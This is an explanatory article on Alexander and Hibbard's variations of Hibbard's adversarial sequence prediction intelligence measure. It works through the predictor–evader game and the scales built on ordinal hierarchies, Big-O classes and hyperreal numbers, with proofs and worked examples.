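# Alexander and Hibbard's variations on Hibbard's intelligence measure

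## The prediction game and Hibbard's original scale

An intelligence measure, in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a rule that gives a score to any program that predicts or acts, whatever its design. In 2011 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed one based on a guessing game, in which a program scores higher if it can learn to predict opponents that use more computing time. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) separated two ideas in that proposal. The first is to grade a predictor by how fast the running times of the opponents it beats can grow. The second is the particular scale Hibbard used to measure that growth, which they call somewhat arbitrary. Other scales, such as infinite ordinal numbers or the Big-O classes of computer science, yield other measures. "Growth rate" in the title means the rate at which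 an opponent's runtime rises as the game goes on, not the speed at which an AI improves.

Marcus Hutter, who co-authored the measure that Hibbard had set out to replace, edited the paper for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. The title page names Samuel Allen Alexander, of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's New York office, as primary author. Hibbard later said that Alexander "really wrote it" and that he himself had only made a few comments, so the variations are mostly Alexander's work on Hibbard's idea.

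### Why Hibbard wanted a ladder

The measure Hibbard objected to comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. An agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's score is a weighted sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the weight is 1/1,024 if the shortest program is 10 bits long and about a millionth if it is 20 bits long.

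The weights come from Occam's razor. An agent that has seen only a little of its environment can explain its observations in many ways, and the sensible policy is to bet on the simplest explanation. A test should reward that policy on average, so simple environments get more weight. Legg and Hutter considered weighting by difficulty and decided against it, partly because a complex environment, meaning one with a long program, can still be easy. Their example is an enormously complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

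Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argued that Occam's razor applies to answers. When an agent looks for a program to explain its observations, a shorter program is a better answer. In the Legg–Hutter sum, though, the programs are the questions, and longer questions tend to be harder, so arguably they should weigh more. (The shorter version that Hibbard published in 2009 keeps this point, with a note that reviewers had discouraged it.) But no weighted average over infinitely many environments can keep giving more weight to more complex ones, because if the total weight is finite, the weights have to shrink towards zero as complexity increases.

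Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, raised two objections to the Legg–Hutter measure. First, for any small number ε, all the environments beyond some level of complexity together contribute less than ε, while one simple environment contributes far more. He wrote that we do not judge human intelligence like that. Second, the measure counts rewards from the first step, whereas people get time to learn before anyone judges them. Hibbard therefore replaced the weighted average with a sequence of ever larger and harder sets of environments, and an agent's score is the highest set it can pass. This method needs no weights, so it avoids having to give complex environments ever smaller ones.

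### The game

Hibbard took his environments from a game he had described three years earlier in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008), in which a *predictor* plays against an *evader*. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 at the same time and then see each other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. The game is mathematically the same as matching pennies.

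Both players are Turing machines, that is, programs in the standard mathematical model of a computer, and both must always halt with an answer. Write x₁, x₂, ... for the evader's digits and y₁, y₂, ... for the predictor's guesses. Each player's next digit depends on the other's whole past:

xₙ₊₁ = e(y₁, ..., yₙ) and yₙ₊₁ = p(x₁, ..., xₙ)

In round 1, the predictor and the evader both run on an empty history. Both must be deterministic. This restriction matters because, as Hibbard noted, a truly random player would win half the rounds against any opponent.

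The predictor p *learns* the evader e if there is some round after which p wins every round. A predictor can therefore err through the first billion rounds and still learn its opponent, provided it never errs again, but it has not learned if it keeps erring even once in every million rounds. The definition gives the agent time to learn, which answers Hibbard's second complaint, but it does not measure how long the learning took.

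Some evaders ignore the guesses and output a sequence fixed in advance. Playing against them is ordinary sequence prediction, and Legg (2006) had already proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any predictor p, let the first digit be the opposite of p's first guess, the second digit the opposite of what p guesses after seeing the first, and so on. A program can compute this sequence by running p, and p gets every digit wrong. No predictor can therefore beat all evaders, so a measure has to be based on which ones it beats.

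Hibbard sorted evaders by computing time. His 2011 paper defines an evader's runtime t(n) as the number of steps it performs before it produces its n-th digit. Legg had used the same definition for sequences, and for a fixed sequence t(n) is a definite number. But if an evader reacts to guesses, its runtime can depend on what its opponent guesses. For example, an evader might take about n steps if the first guess was 0, but about 2ⁿ steps if the first guess was 1. The 2011 wording does not settle which guesses the evader has seen when its runtime is measured.

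Alexander and Hibbard mention a "minor (and fortunately, easy-to-fix) error" in the earlier paper but don't say what it is. Comparing the two definitions suggests that this is the error they mean. In their version, the runtime tₑ(n) is the largest number of steps that e takes on any history of n guesses. For example, tₑ(2) is the largest number of steps e takes on any of the histories 00, 01, 10 and 11. Under this definition, the two-speed evader above has a runtime of about 2ⁿ regardless of its opponent.

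Comparing runtimes requires one more definition. A function f *majorizes* g if f(n) is larger than g(n) for every n beyond some point. For example, n² majorizes 10n + 5. At n = 10, n² is still smaller (100 versus 105), but it is larger for every n from 11 on. The definition allows finitely many early exceptions, just as the prediction game allows finitely many early mistakes.

### The original scale

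The levels of Hibbard's scale come from the *primitive recursive functions*, which are the functions that a program can compute using ordinary arithmetic and loops, provided it works out the number of passes through each loop before the loop starts. Nearly every function used in practice is primitive recursive. *Primitive Recursive Functions* (1947) gives the usual first examples: repeated adding of 1 gives addition, repeated addition gives multiplication, and repeated multiplication gives powers. Some computable functions grow faster than every primitive recursive function, and this limits the scale.

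Hibbard took his ordered list of functions from Liu's *An Enumeration of the Primitive Recursive Functions Without Repetition* (1960). Liu starts from an existing list in which the same function can appear many times. At each step he checks a range of inputs, which widens from step to step, and picks the earliest entry that differs within that range from every function already picked. The resulting list contains every one-variable primitive recursive function exactly once. Its order depends on the starting list, so a different starting list could give different scores.

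Call Liu's functions g₁, g₂, g₃, and so on. The yardstick for level m is

f_m(k) = the largest value gᵢ(j) with i from 1 to m and j from 0 to k

Taking the maximum over j ensures that f_m(k) never decreases as k grows. Taking the maximum over i ensures that f_m is at least as high as the function for the level below, so every evader on one level is also on the next. The *original Hibbard measure* of a predictor is the largest m such that the predictor learns every evader whose runtime f_m majorizes. The measure is 0 if the predictor fails at level 1 and ∞ if it passes every level. The 2011 paper leaves the infinite case implicit, and the 2021 paper adds it.

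Hibbard recommended starting the list with functions that have small values, to distinguish weak predictors from one another. He suggested gᵢ(k) = i for the first hundred functions and gᵢ(k) = (i − 100)·k for the next hundred. On that list f₁₀₀(k) is always 100. Level 100 then contains the evaders that, from some round on, answer in fewer than 100 steps however long the game has lasted, so they can read only a small part of a long history. Level 103 has the yardstick f₁₀₃(k) = max(100, 3k), which is still 100 at k = 20 but reaches 150 at k = 50 and keeps rising.

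Runtime, like program length, can be a poor guide to how hard an evader is to predict. An evader that spends a million steps and then always plays 0 is slow but easy to predict. Hibbard's scale still works because a predictor passes a level only by learning every evader within the time limit, so the hard evaders determine its score.

### The predictor that wins by simulation

Alexander and Hibbard prove in Proposition 8 that for every level m, some predictor scores at least m. Without this result, the scale would be of little use, since its higher levels might be unreachable. The method comes from Legg, who used it on fixed sequences with a time limit of 2ⁿ, and Hibbard extended it to evaders that react to the predictor.

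Fix a computable function f as a time budget, and number all Turing machines T₁, T₂, T₃, and so on. To make its guess for round n + 1, the predictor p_f does the following:

1. It works out its own past guesses y₁, ..., yₙ by running itself on the shorter histories.
2. It takes the first n machines, T₁ to Tₙ, as suspects.
3. It runs each suspect on every stage of the guess history, with f(j) steps allowed on the first j guesses. It strikes off any machine that halted in time at an earlier stage with a digit that the real evader did not play. It also passes over, for this round, any machine that fails to halt within f(n) steps on the full history.
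4. It plays the digit that the lowest-numbered remaining machine outputs. If no machine remains, it plays 0.

The third step deliberately keeps a machine on the list even if it ran over budget in an early round, because the real evader may have done the same before its runtime settled below f. The budget also prevents p_f from getting stuck on machines that never halt.

Now suppose that the evader is the k-th machine, T_k. From round k + 1 on, T_k is among the suspects, and it cannot fail the check against the evader's past digits because those digits are its own. So whenever the budget suffices, meaning f(n) is larger than tₑ(n), T_k remains a suspect, and p_f plays either T_k's digit or that of a lower-numbered machine. T_k's digit is always right. If a lower machine's digit is wrong, that machine has output, within budget, a digit that the evader did not play, so it is permanently ruled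 out. Each of the k − 1 lower machines can cause at most one such error, so after round k at most k − 1 guesses are wrong in rounds where the budget suffices.

For example, suppose T₁ always plays 0, T₂ always plays 1, and T₃ plays 0 first and then the opposite of the last guess. All three stay within budget, and the real evader is T₃.

| Round | Suspects | Machine p_f follows | Guess | Evader's digit |
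|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none, so 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | T₁ | T₁ | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | T₁, T₂ | none, so 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | T₁ to T₃ | T₃ | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | T₁ to T₄ | T₃ | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | T₁ to T₅ | T₃ | 1 | 1 |

In round 2 the predictor follows T₁, which matched the evader's first digit, but the guess is wrong and T₁ is eliminated. In round 3 it has no candidate left, because T₂ would have opened with a 1, and the default guess of 0 is wrong too. In round 4 T₃ becomes a candidate and the errors stop. The evader still plays the opposite of the last guess, but p_f can now use its own last guess to predict the evader's next digit.

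Here both errors fall before round 4, so the predictor makes none of the k − 1 = 2 later errors it is allowed. It would make one if T₃ were a machine that plays 0 for ten rounds and 1 ever after. The predictor would then follow T₁ through round 10, err in round 11, drop T₁ and be right from round 12 on.

The proposition follows from using f_m as the budget. If f_m majorizes an evader's runtime, the budget is too small in only finitely many rounds, and p_f makes only finitely many mistakes in the remaining rounds, so it learns the evader. This holds for every evader on level m, so the predictor scores at least m.

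Hibbard showed that a predictor always has a finite score if its computing time stays below some primitive recursive function. By Legg's construction, an evader that runs such a predictor and plays the opposite of its prediction is itself fast enough to belong to some level, so the predictor fails at that level. A predictor with more time can pass every level. Let its time budget be f(n) = f_n(n) + 1. For every m, this exceeds f_m(n) from n = m on, so it eventually exceeds the time limit of every level. The function f is computable but not primitive recursive, and the predictor that uses it scores ∞. Any predictor that also learns slower evaders gets the same score, so the original scale does not distinguish between them.

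### The finite-state version

The 2011 paper also contains a second measure, which the 2021 paper does not take up. Hibbard argued that finite-state machines are more realistic players than Turing machines because, according to current physics, the universe holds only a finite amount of information. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and a table that gives, for each state and each incoming digit, the next state and the digit to output. In this measure, level m contains all evaders with at most m states. This set is finite, so if a predictor learns all of them, there is a last round t in which it errs against at least one of them. The predictor's score is the pair (m, t), where a larger m is better and, for the same m, a smaller t is better.

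At level 1, an evader has a single state and can only react to the last guess, so there are four evaders: always 0, always 1, copy the last guess, and play its opposite. (In round 1 each acts as if the last guess had been 0.) Hibbard's predictor for this level lists the four, guesses the digit that the first remaining evader would play, and removes each evader that would have played a wrong digit. With the list in this order, its last error comes in round 3, against the evader that plays the opposite. It fails at level 2, where an evader that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 empties the list, so its score is (1, 3). Putting "play its opposite" first moves the last error to round 2, for a score of (1, 2). The finite version thus gives credit for fast learning, which the original Hibbard measure ignores.

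## Ordinal numbers as levels of intelligence

To separate Hibbard's idea from his scale, Alexander and Hibbard first define the growth rate H(f) of any function f as the smallest m such that the yardstick f_m majorizes f, or ∞ if no yardstick does. On Hibbard's suggested list, a runtime of 2n + 10 has growth rate 103, because f₁₀₃(n) is 3n for large n while f₁₀₂(n) is only 2n.

With H in hand, the original score takes three steps:

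1. For each level m, collect the evaders whose runtimes have a growth rate of at most m.
2. Find the levels at which the predictor learns every evader collected.
3. Take the canonical upper bound of those levels. For natural numbers this is the largest one, or ∞ if they go on forever.

These steps don't depend on Liu's list, so any other way of measuring growth rates can replace H, and the result is another adversarial sequence prediction intelligence (ASPI) measure. The only requirement is that the new number system has a standard way to pick one bound for a bounded set. Without such a way, the steps give a taxonomy of nested classes instead of a single score.

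### Why real numbers may not be enough

Theorem 18 of the paper shows that real numbers cannot rank all functions from the natural numbers to the natural numbers. No rule F that gives each function a real number can meet two conditions at once. The first is that F(f) is larger than F(g) whenever f majorizes g. The second is that F is unbounded, meaning that for every real number r, some function scores above r.

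Because F is unbounded, there are functions f₀, f₁, f₂, ... with F(fₙ) > n for every n. (These are arbitrary functions, not Hibbard's yardsticks.) Now define

g(n) = f₀(n) + f₁(n) + ... + fₙ(n)

For n ≥ k, this sum includes f_k(n), so g(n) is at least f_k(n). Majorizing requires g(n) to be strictly larger, and all the other terms could be 0, so 1 must be added to the sum, a small correction the paper omits. With it, g majorizes every f_k, so F(g) > k for every natural number k. By the Archimedean property, no real number is that large, so F cannot exist. Hibbard's scale avoids the contradiction only because it can give such a g the value ∞.

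The theorem covers all functions, though, and an evader's runtime is always computable. A suitable real-valued scale does exist for computable functions, which the paper does not mention. List the computable functions as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, ..., and let w(f) be the sum of 1/2ⁱ over every i for which f majorizes φᵢ. If f majorizes g, then f also majorizes everything that g majorizes, so the sum for f includes every term in the sum for g, plus the term for g itself, and w(f) > w(g). The values of w get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reach it, so the scale 1/(2 − w(f)) is unbounded and meets both conditions. The proof of Theorem 18 fails here because there may be no program that produces the sequence f₀, f₁, f₂, .... Without such a program, g need not be computable, and if it is not, it cannot be an evader's runtime. Nobody would want to use this scale, and its values depend on the order of the list,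 just as Hibbard's do. But because the scale exists, Theorem 18 does not prove that runtimes need other number systems, though it is still a reason to try them.

Alexander and Hibbard add a looser argument, which they label informal, about intelligence itself. It concerns a series of AGIs X₁, X₂, X₃, ..., each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another AGI, Y, that is more intelligent than all of them. If "significantly more" means at least one point more, the scores of the Xs eventually pass any real number that Y could have. They think such a series of AGIs is at least plausible and that it would be hard to show otherwise. The conclusion depends on the one-point minimum. Without it, the Xs could score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, rising forever, and Y could score 1. Someone who thinks that significant improvements can correspond to ever smaller steps on the scale can therefore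 still measure intelligence with real numbers.

### Ordinals up to ε₀

Ordinal numbers extend counting beyond the finite numbers. After 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, the smallest infinite ordinal, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on up to ω·2, and much later by ω², ω³ and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ ("epsilon nought") is the smallest one above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and all taller towers of this kind. The order of addition matters. Adding a person to the front of an endless queue only moves everyone back one place, so 1+ω = ω, but adding a person behind the whole queue creates a new place after all the others, so ω+1 is larger than ω.

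Ordinals suit the recipe because every non-empty set of ordinals has a smallest member and every set of ordinals has a smallest upper bound, its *supremum*. The first property gives a definite growth rate to any function that some level majorizes, and the second gives each predictor a definite score. Ordinals also extend far enough for the informal argument, because adding 1 to a finite number repeatedly never reaches ω.

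Every ordinal other than 0 is either a successor, which has the form α+1, or a limit, such as ω or ω², which has no ordinal immediately before it. Defining a function at a limit level λ requires a way to approach λ from below. A *fundamental sequence* for λ is an increasing sequence λ[0], λ[1], λ[2], ... whose supremum is λ, and it serves this purpose. The paper uses the standard fundamental sequences.

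| Limit λ | λ[0] | λ[1] | λ[2] | λ[3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ω² | 0 | ω | ω·2 | ω·3 |
| ω^ω | 1 | ω | ω² | ω³ |
| ω^ω + ω | ω^ω | ω^ω + 1 | ω^ω + 2 | ω^ω + 3 |
| ε₀ | ω | ω^ω | ω^(ω^ω) | ω^(ω^(ω^ω)) |

Every nonzero ordinal below ε₀ can be written as a sum of powers of ω, from largest to smallest. The fundamental sequence changes only the last power in the sum. If that power is ω^(α+1), the n-th term of the sequence replaces it with ω^α·n. If it is ω^μ for a limit μ, the n-th term replaces it with ω^(μ[n]).

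### The slow-growing and fast-growing hierarchies

In *The slow-growing and the Grzegorczyk hierarchies* (1983), Cichon and Wainer described these two families as the principal and extreme examples of "majorization hierarchies", in which each ordinal has its own function and higher ordinals have faster-growing ones. Here s_α denotes the slow-growing function at level α and h_α the fast-growing one.

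| Level | Slow-growing | Fast-growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | s₀(n) = 0 | h₀(n) = n + 1 |
| Successor α+1 | s_α(n) + 1 | h_α applied n times, starting from n |
| Limit λ | the value at n of the function for level λ[n] | the same rule |

At n = 3, the slow-growing function at level ω has the value 3, because ω[3] = 3 and s₃ is always 3. Level ω² gives 9, since ω²[3] = ω·3 and each ω contributes 3. In effect, the function replaces every ω with n, so level ω^ω gives 3³ = 27. At level ε₀, the fundamental sequence leads to a tower of four ωs, so the value is a tower of four 3s. This equals 3 to the power 7,625,597,484,987, which has about 3.6 trillion digits.

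At n = 3, the level 1 function in the fast-growing hierarchy adds 1 three times, which gives 6. In general, h₁(n) = 2n. Level 2 doubles 3 three times, which gives 24, and in general h₂(n) = n·2ⁿ. Level 3 applies h₂ three times, going from 3 to 24, then to 402,653,184, and then to 402,653,184 · 2^402,653,184, which has about 121 million digits. Level ω has the same value as level 3 at n = 3, because ω[3] = 3, but at n = 4 it uses h₄. For h₃(4), the table in BusyBeaverWiki's *Fast-Growing Hierarchy* gives only a lower bound, 10^(10^(10^20)).

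A predictor's *slow-growing measure* is the supremum of all levels α, up to and including ε₀, at which it learns every evader whose runtime is majorized by s_α. If this holds at α = ε₀, the measure is ∞. The *fast-growing measure* is defined the same way, with h_α in place of s_α. For every α below ε₀, the simulating predictor scores at least α on the slow-growing measure with time budget s_α, and on the fast-growing measure with time budget h_α.

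Because the measure takes a supremum, a predictor that passes every finite level but fails at ω gets the same score, ω, as one that passes ω but fails at ω+1.

The low slow-growing levels are easy to interpret. Level ω contains the evaders that eventually take fewer than n steps on a history of n guesses, and level ω² contains those that eventually take fewer than n². Every polynomial runtime has a growth rate below ω^ω. Runtimes of 2ⁿ and 1000ⁿ both have growth rate exactly ω^ω, because they outgrow all the lower yardsticks, which are polynomials, but grow more slowly than nⁿ. The fast-growing scale is much coarser here, since n², n¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2ⁿ all have growth rate 2, but it reaches much further. Alexander and Hibbard point out this trade-off between the two measures.

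### How the scales line up

The paper does not work out where one scale runs out relative to another, but short proofs are available.

*The original Hibbard measure is infinite exactly when the fast-growing measure is at least ω.* The lecture notes *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) include the main fact needed, that the finite fast-growing levels exhaust the primitive recursive functions. Each of Hibbard's yardsticks f_m is primitive recursive, so some h_k with finite k majorizes it. Conversely, each h_k with finite k is primitive recursive, so it appears in Liu's list, and the yardsticks from that position on are at least as high as h_k. The two families of levels therefore contain the same evaders overall, so a predictor passes all of Hibbard's levels if and only if it passes all the finite fast-growing ones, which is what a score of at least ω requires.

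The function h_ω grows faster than all of these. According to *Fusible numbers and Peano Arithmetic* (2020), it matches the Ackermann function up to a constant shift in n. The Ackermann function is computable but not primitive recursive.

*A fast-growing measure of 4 or more makes the slow-growing measure infinite.* It is enough to show that h₄ majorizes s_ε₀, whose value at n is a tower of n + 1 copies of n. A step here means replacing x with 2ˣ. For x ≥ n ≥ 4, nˣ is at most 2^(2ˣ), so the tower is at most the result of taking 2n steps from n. Since h₂(x) is at least 2ˣ, h₃(m) is at least the result of taking m steps from m. Taking m = h₃(n), which is larger than 2n, shows that h₃(h₃(n)) exceeds the tower. Since h₄(n) is at least h₃(h₃(n)), it exceeds the tower too.

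A fast-growing measure of 3 does not guarantee a slow-growing measure of ∞. At n = 3, s_ε₀(3) already has trillions of digits, while h₃(3) has about 121 million digits. For large n, s_ε₀ exceeds any fixed power of h₃, so an evader has enough time to run the simulating predictor with budget h₃ and play the opposite of its guess. The predictor passes every slow-growing level below ε₀ but fails at ε₀, so its slow-growing measure is ε₀, not ∞.

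The same kind of evader determines the fast-growing scores of other simulating predictors. Buchholz and Wainer (1987), in *Provably Computable Functions and the Fast Growing Hierarchy*, showed that each level majorizes every function computable within a time limit given by applying a lower level's function some fixed number of times. An evader that runs the predictor with budget h_α stays within such a limit when α is at least 2, so the predictor fails at α+1 and scores exactly α.

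| Time budget of the simulating predictor | Slow-growing measure | Original Hibbard measure | Fast-growing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | ω^ω | finite | 2 |
| h₃ | ε₀ | finite | 3 |
| h₄ | ∞ | finite | 4 |
| h_ω | ∞ | ∞ | ω |
| h_(ω+1) | ∞ | ∞ | ω+1 |
| h_ε₀ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

An infinite ordinal score therefore does not mean that a predictor is stronger. The predictor with budget h₄ is beyond every level of the slow-growing scale, including the infinite ones, but Hibbard's measure, which uses natural numbers, still gives it a finite score.

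### Level ε₀ and the meaning of "infinite"

Logicians already knew that level ε₀ on the fast-growing scale marks a limit of Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. A computable function is *provably total* in Peano arithmetic if the axioms prove that some program for the function halts on every input. Buchholz and Wainer proved that every h_α below level ε₀ is provably total, and that for any provably total function, one of these h_α majorizes it. The function h_ε₀ is also total, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it is.

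A predictor scores at least ε₀ on the fast-growing measure exactly when it learns every evader that Peano arithmetic can prove always halts, which gives this score a meaning without ordinals. If Peano arithmetic proves that an evader always halts, it also proves that the evader's runtime is total, so the evader belongs to some level below ε₀ and the predictor learns it. For the converse, any evader on a level α below ε₀ can be given a clock that would stop it after h_α(n) steps, with a longer limit for the finitely many early exceptions. The clock never stops the evader early, so its digits stay the same, but Peano arithmetic can now prove that the program always halts. A predictor that learns all provably halting evaders therefore learns this one, and hence the original.

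One can build an evader beyond the boundary from Goodstein sequences. Each sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2. The first step replaces every 2 by a 3 and subtracts 1, the next replaces every 3 by a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes almost exactly h₃(3) steps to reach 0, the 121-million-digit number above. Every such sequence reaches 0, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this general statement. Before its nth move, an evader could compute the sequence starting from n and then play 0. It would always halt, but its runtime would outgrow every level below ε₀. It would also be trivial to predict, so a predictor need not prove that an evader halts in order to learn it.

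A score of ∞ means only that a predictor has passed the last level on the scale, not that it learns every evader, which no predictor can do. One can tell such predictors apart by extending either hierarchy past ε₀, but this requires fundamental sequences for larger ordinals. Alexander and Hibbard note that these sequences become harder to choose, and less canonical, as the ordinals grow.

### Other rules give other scores

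Even below ε₀, the scores depend on conventions, some of which are harmless. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) defines each fast-growing successor by applying the previous function n + 1 times, which changes level 1 from 2n to 2n + 1. Using the Hardy hierarchy makes a bigger difference. It starts from H₀(n) = n, and each step shifts the input by 1, so H_(α+1)(n) = H_α(n+1). Its level ω^α is the same function as h_α, and both scales end at ε₀. A predictor that passes fast-growing level 2 and fails at level 3 therefore has a Hardy score between ω² and ω³, a range in which the Hardy measure has infinitely many levels to distinguish predictors.

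The choice of fundamental sequences can matter far more, especially for the slow-growing measure. Moser (2023), in *Cichon's Conjecture on the Slow Growing Hierarchy*, gives fundamental sequences, due to Andreas Weiermann, that make the "slow-growing" hierarchy grow fast, and concludes that the name is a misnomer. They replace an ω standing alone by n + 1, plus 1 more for every term in front of it. At n = 3, ω² first becomes ω + ω + ω + ω. The four ωs then contribute 4, 5, 6 and 7, for a total of 22, whereas without the extra 1s they would contribute 4 each, for a total of 16. The difference is small at this level, but at higher levels longer sums produce larger numbers, which in turn produce longer sums.

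According to Weiermann's *What Makes A (Pointwise) Subrecursive Hierarchy Slow Growing?* (1999), the standard sequences keep each level below ε₀ under some elementary function, roughly a tower of exponentials of fixed height. With other natural choices of sequences, the hierarchy matches the fast-growing one. A predictor that scores ∞ on the standard slow-growing scale could then get an ordinal below ε₀ on a scale that uses those sequences, even though it learns the same evaders.

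The change in the sequences can be tiny. *An extremely sharp phase transition threshold for the slow growing hierarchy* (Weiermann, 2006) studies sequences that depend on a real number ε, for a hierarchy extended to the Howard–Bachmann ordinal, which is far larger than ε₀. At ε = 0, a single elementary function eventually exceeds every level, but for any ε above 0, the hierarchy covers all the functions that are provably total in a theory much stronger than Peano arithmetic.

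With the usual sequences, the slow-growing hierarchy needs all the levels below the Howard–Bachmann ordinal to cover what the fast-growing one covers below ε₀. Specialists have misjudged such comparisons too. In *Slow growing versus fast growing* (1989), Wainer withdrew his earlier claim about the level at which the slow-growing hierarchy catches up with the fast-growing one.

The fast-growing measure is more stable at its upper end. In the 1999 work, Weiermann considered only sequences whose fast-growing hierarchies still match Peano arithmetic. With any of these sequences, a predictor reaches ε₀ on the fast-growing scale by learning the evaders that Peano arithmetic can prove always halt.

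## Big-O classes, hyperreal numbers and surreal numbers

The slow-growing and fast-growing measures compare runtimes with a fixed hierarchy of functions indexed by ordinals, and they yield single scores because every set of ordinals has a least upper bound. Growth rates can also be compared directly, without a hierarchy, but a set of growth rates may have no least upper bound. Suppose a predictor learns every evader whose runtime is at most some power of n. Any function f that outgrows every power of n is an upper bound for this predictor's successes. But √f is also an upper bound, because f outgrows the square of every power of n, and √f grows more slowly than f. Since there is no least upper bound to serve as the predictor's score, comparing growth rates directly gives a taxonomy of predictors instead of a single score for each.

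### Big-O and Big-Θ classes

Computer scientists usually measure runtime complexity with Big-O and similar notations instead of real numbers, an example that *The Archimedean trap* (2020) uses. A function g is in O(f) if, for some constant C, g(n) is at most C·f(n) for all large enough n. It is in Θ(f) if g(n) is also at least some positive constant times f(n) for all large enough n. So 5n + 3 is in O(n), O(n²) and Θ(n), but not in Θ(n²).

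Alexander and Hibbard put a predictor in the class O(f) if it learns every evader whose runtime is in O(f), and in the class Θ(f) if it learns every evader whose runtime is in Θ(f). The O classes of predictors nest in the opposite order to those of functions. Because every function in O(n²) is also in O(n³), a predictor in the class O(n³) learns every evader whose runtime is in O(n²), and so is also in the class O(n²).

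For every computable f, some predictor belongs to both classes. Proposition 21 proves this using the simulating predictor, which tests candidate machines under a time budget, here set to n·f(n) + 1. If an evader's runtime is at most C·f(n) from some point on, the budget exceeds the runtime once n also reaches C, so the predictor learns the evader. The factor n lets the same budget work for every constant C. For example, if f(n) = n², an evader that takes 1,000n² steps exceeds the budget of n³ + 1 until n = 1,000 and stays within it from then on. Since Θ(f) is a subset of O(f), the same predictor belongs to both classes.

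For most functions of interest, though, the two taxonomies are the same, by an argument that Alexander and Hibbard do not make. Suppose a machine can count out f(n) steps in time proportional to f(n), as it can for n², n³ or 2ⁿ. For any evader e with a runtime in O(f), a second evader can run e alongside a clock for f(n) steps, wait until both have finished and then play e's digit. Its runtime is in Θ(f), but it plays the same digits as e. A predictor in the class Θ(f) learns this padded evader and therefore also e, so it belongs to the class O(f) as well.

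If no evader has a runtime in Θ(f), every predictor belongs to the class Θ(f) by default, even one that always guesses 0. This happens when f is √n. A Turing machine reads at most one cell of its tape per step, so an evader that takes fewer than n steps on every history of some length n never sees the end of the history. It therefore does exactly the same on longer histories, and its runtime stops rising. No evader can have a runtime in Θ(√n), because such a runtime would rise forever but stay below n for large n. Of the two taxonomies, only Big-O is worth keeping. The predictor that always guesses 0 is not in the class O(√n), because it fails against the evader that always plays 1.

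### An election among the natural numbers

Neither notation can rank all functions. Let f(n) be n² for even n and 1 for odd n, and compare it with g(n) = n. Each function is larger infinitely often, so neither majorizes the other. Alexander and Hibbard settle such cases by an imaginary election. Every natural number n votes on whether f outgrows g, and it votes yes if f(n) > g(n). It remains to fix which sets of voters win, and they ask for five things:

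- The empty set loses.
- If a set wins, every larger set that contains it wins too.
- Of any set and its complement, at least one wins.
- If two sets win, the voters they have in common also win.
- No single number wins alone, since it would then be a dictator.

The fourth condition makes the comparison transitive. If f beats g on one winning set and g beats h on another, f beats h at least on the overlap, so the overlap must also be a winning set. This would be a bizarre rule for real elections, because if one party won this year and its rival won next year, the voters who switched from the first to the second could win any later election by themselves.

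A family of sets that meets all five conditions is a *free ultrafilter*. It contains every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers, because the complement of each single number wins and so does the intersection of any two winning sets. So if f majorizes g, f wins the election. In the alternating example above, the result depends on whether the free ultrafilter contains the set of even numbers or the set of odd numbers, and both kinds exist.

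Free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can exhibit one. Building one means choosing between each of uncountably many sets and its complement without contradicting an earlier choice. All known existence proofs rely on non-constructive principles such as the axiom of choice, which asserts that suitable choices exist without specifying them. Logicians have proved that no constructive proof is possible.

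The voting idea comes from Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), where the voters are environments and the candidates are Legg–Hutter-style agents. Each environment in an infinite list votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and an ultrafilter decides the result. The margin makes no difference, so a lead of 10,000 points counts as much as a lead of 0.00001. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any non-dictatorial method that respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of candidates only by how voters rank that pair. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that such methods exist when there are infinitely many voters, and that they correspond to free ultrafilters.

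Alexander wanted to use this to prove theorems about intelligence. One theorem concerns a team that acts as agent A if its first observation is an even number and as agent B otherwise. If A beats A′ and B beats B′, the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′. But the proof also shows that a team always ties with one of its members and that the other member's ability has no effect on the result, because either the environments with an even first observation win the vote or the others do. Alexander described the comparisons as purely theoretical and useless for concrete calculation.

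### Hyperreal thresholds

The ultrafilter also turns functions into numbers. Two functions count as equal if they agree on a winning set, and they are added and multiplied value by value. The classes of equal functions are the *hyperreal numbers*. They obey the usual rules of arithmetic, and any two of them are comparable. The hyperreal that contains f is written [f]. For example, [n] is larger than every real number, [n] + 1 = [n + 1], [n]·[n] = [n²], and [1/n], with any value at n = 0, is positive but smaller than every positive real. In this system the growth rate of f is [f].

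The hyperreal measure also needs its own definition of learning. A predictor learns an evader *relative to the ultrafilter* if the set of n for which it guesses digit n + 1 correctly is a winning set. A predictor's hyperreal intelligence is at least [f] if it learns, relative to the ultrafilter, every evader whose runtime has a growth rate below [f]. The simulating predictor with budget f always has intelligence of at least [f], because its budget exceeds each such evader's runtime on a winning set of rounds, it errs in only finitely many of those rounds, and removing finitely many members from a winning set leaves a winning set.

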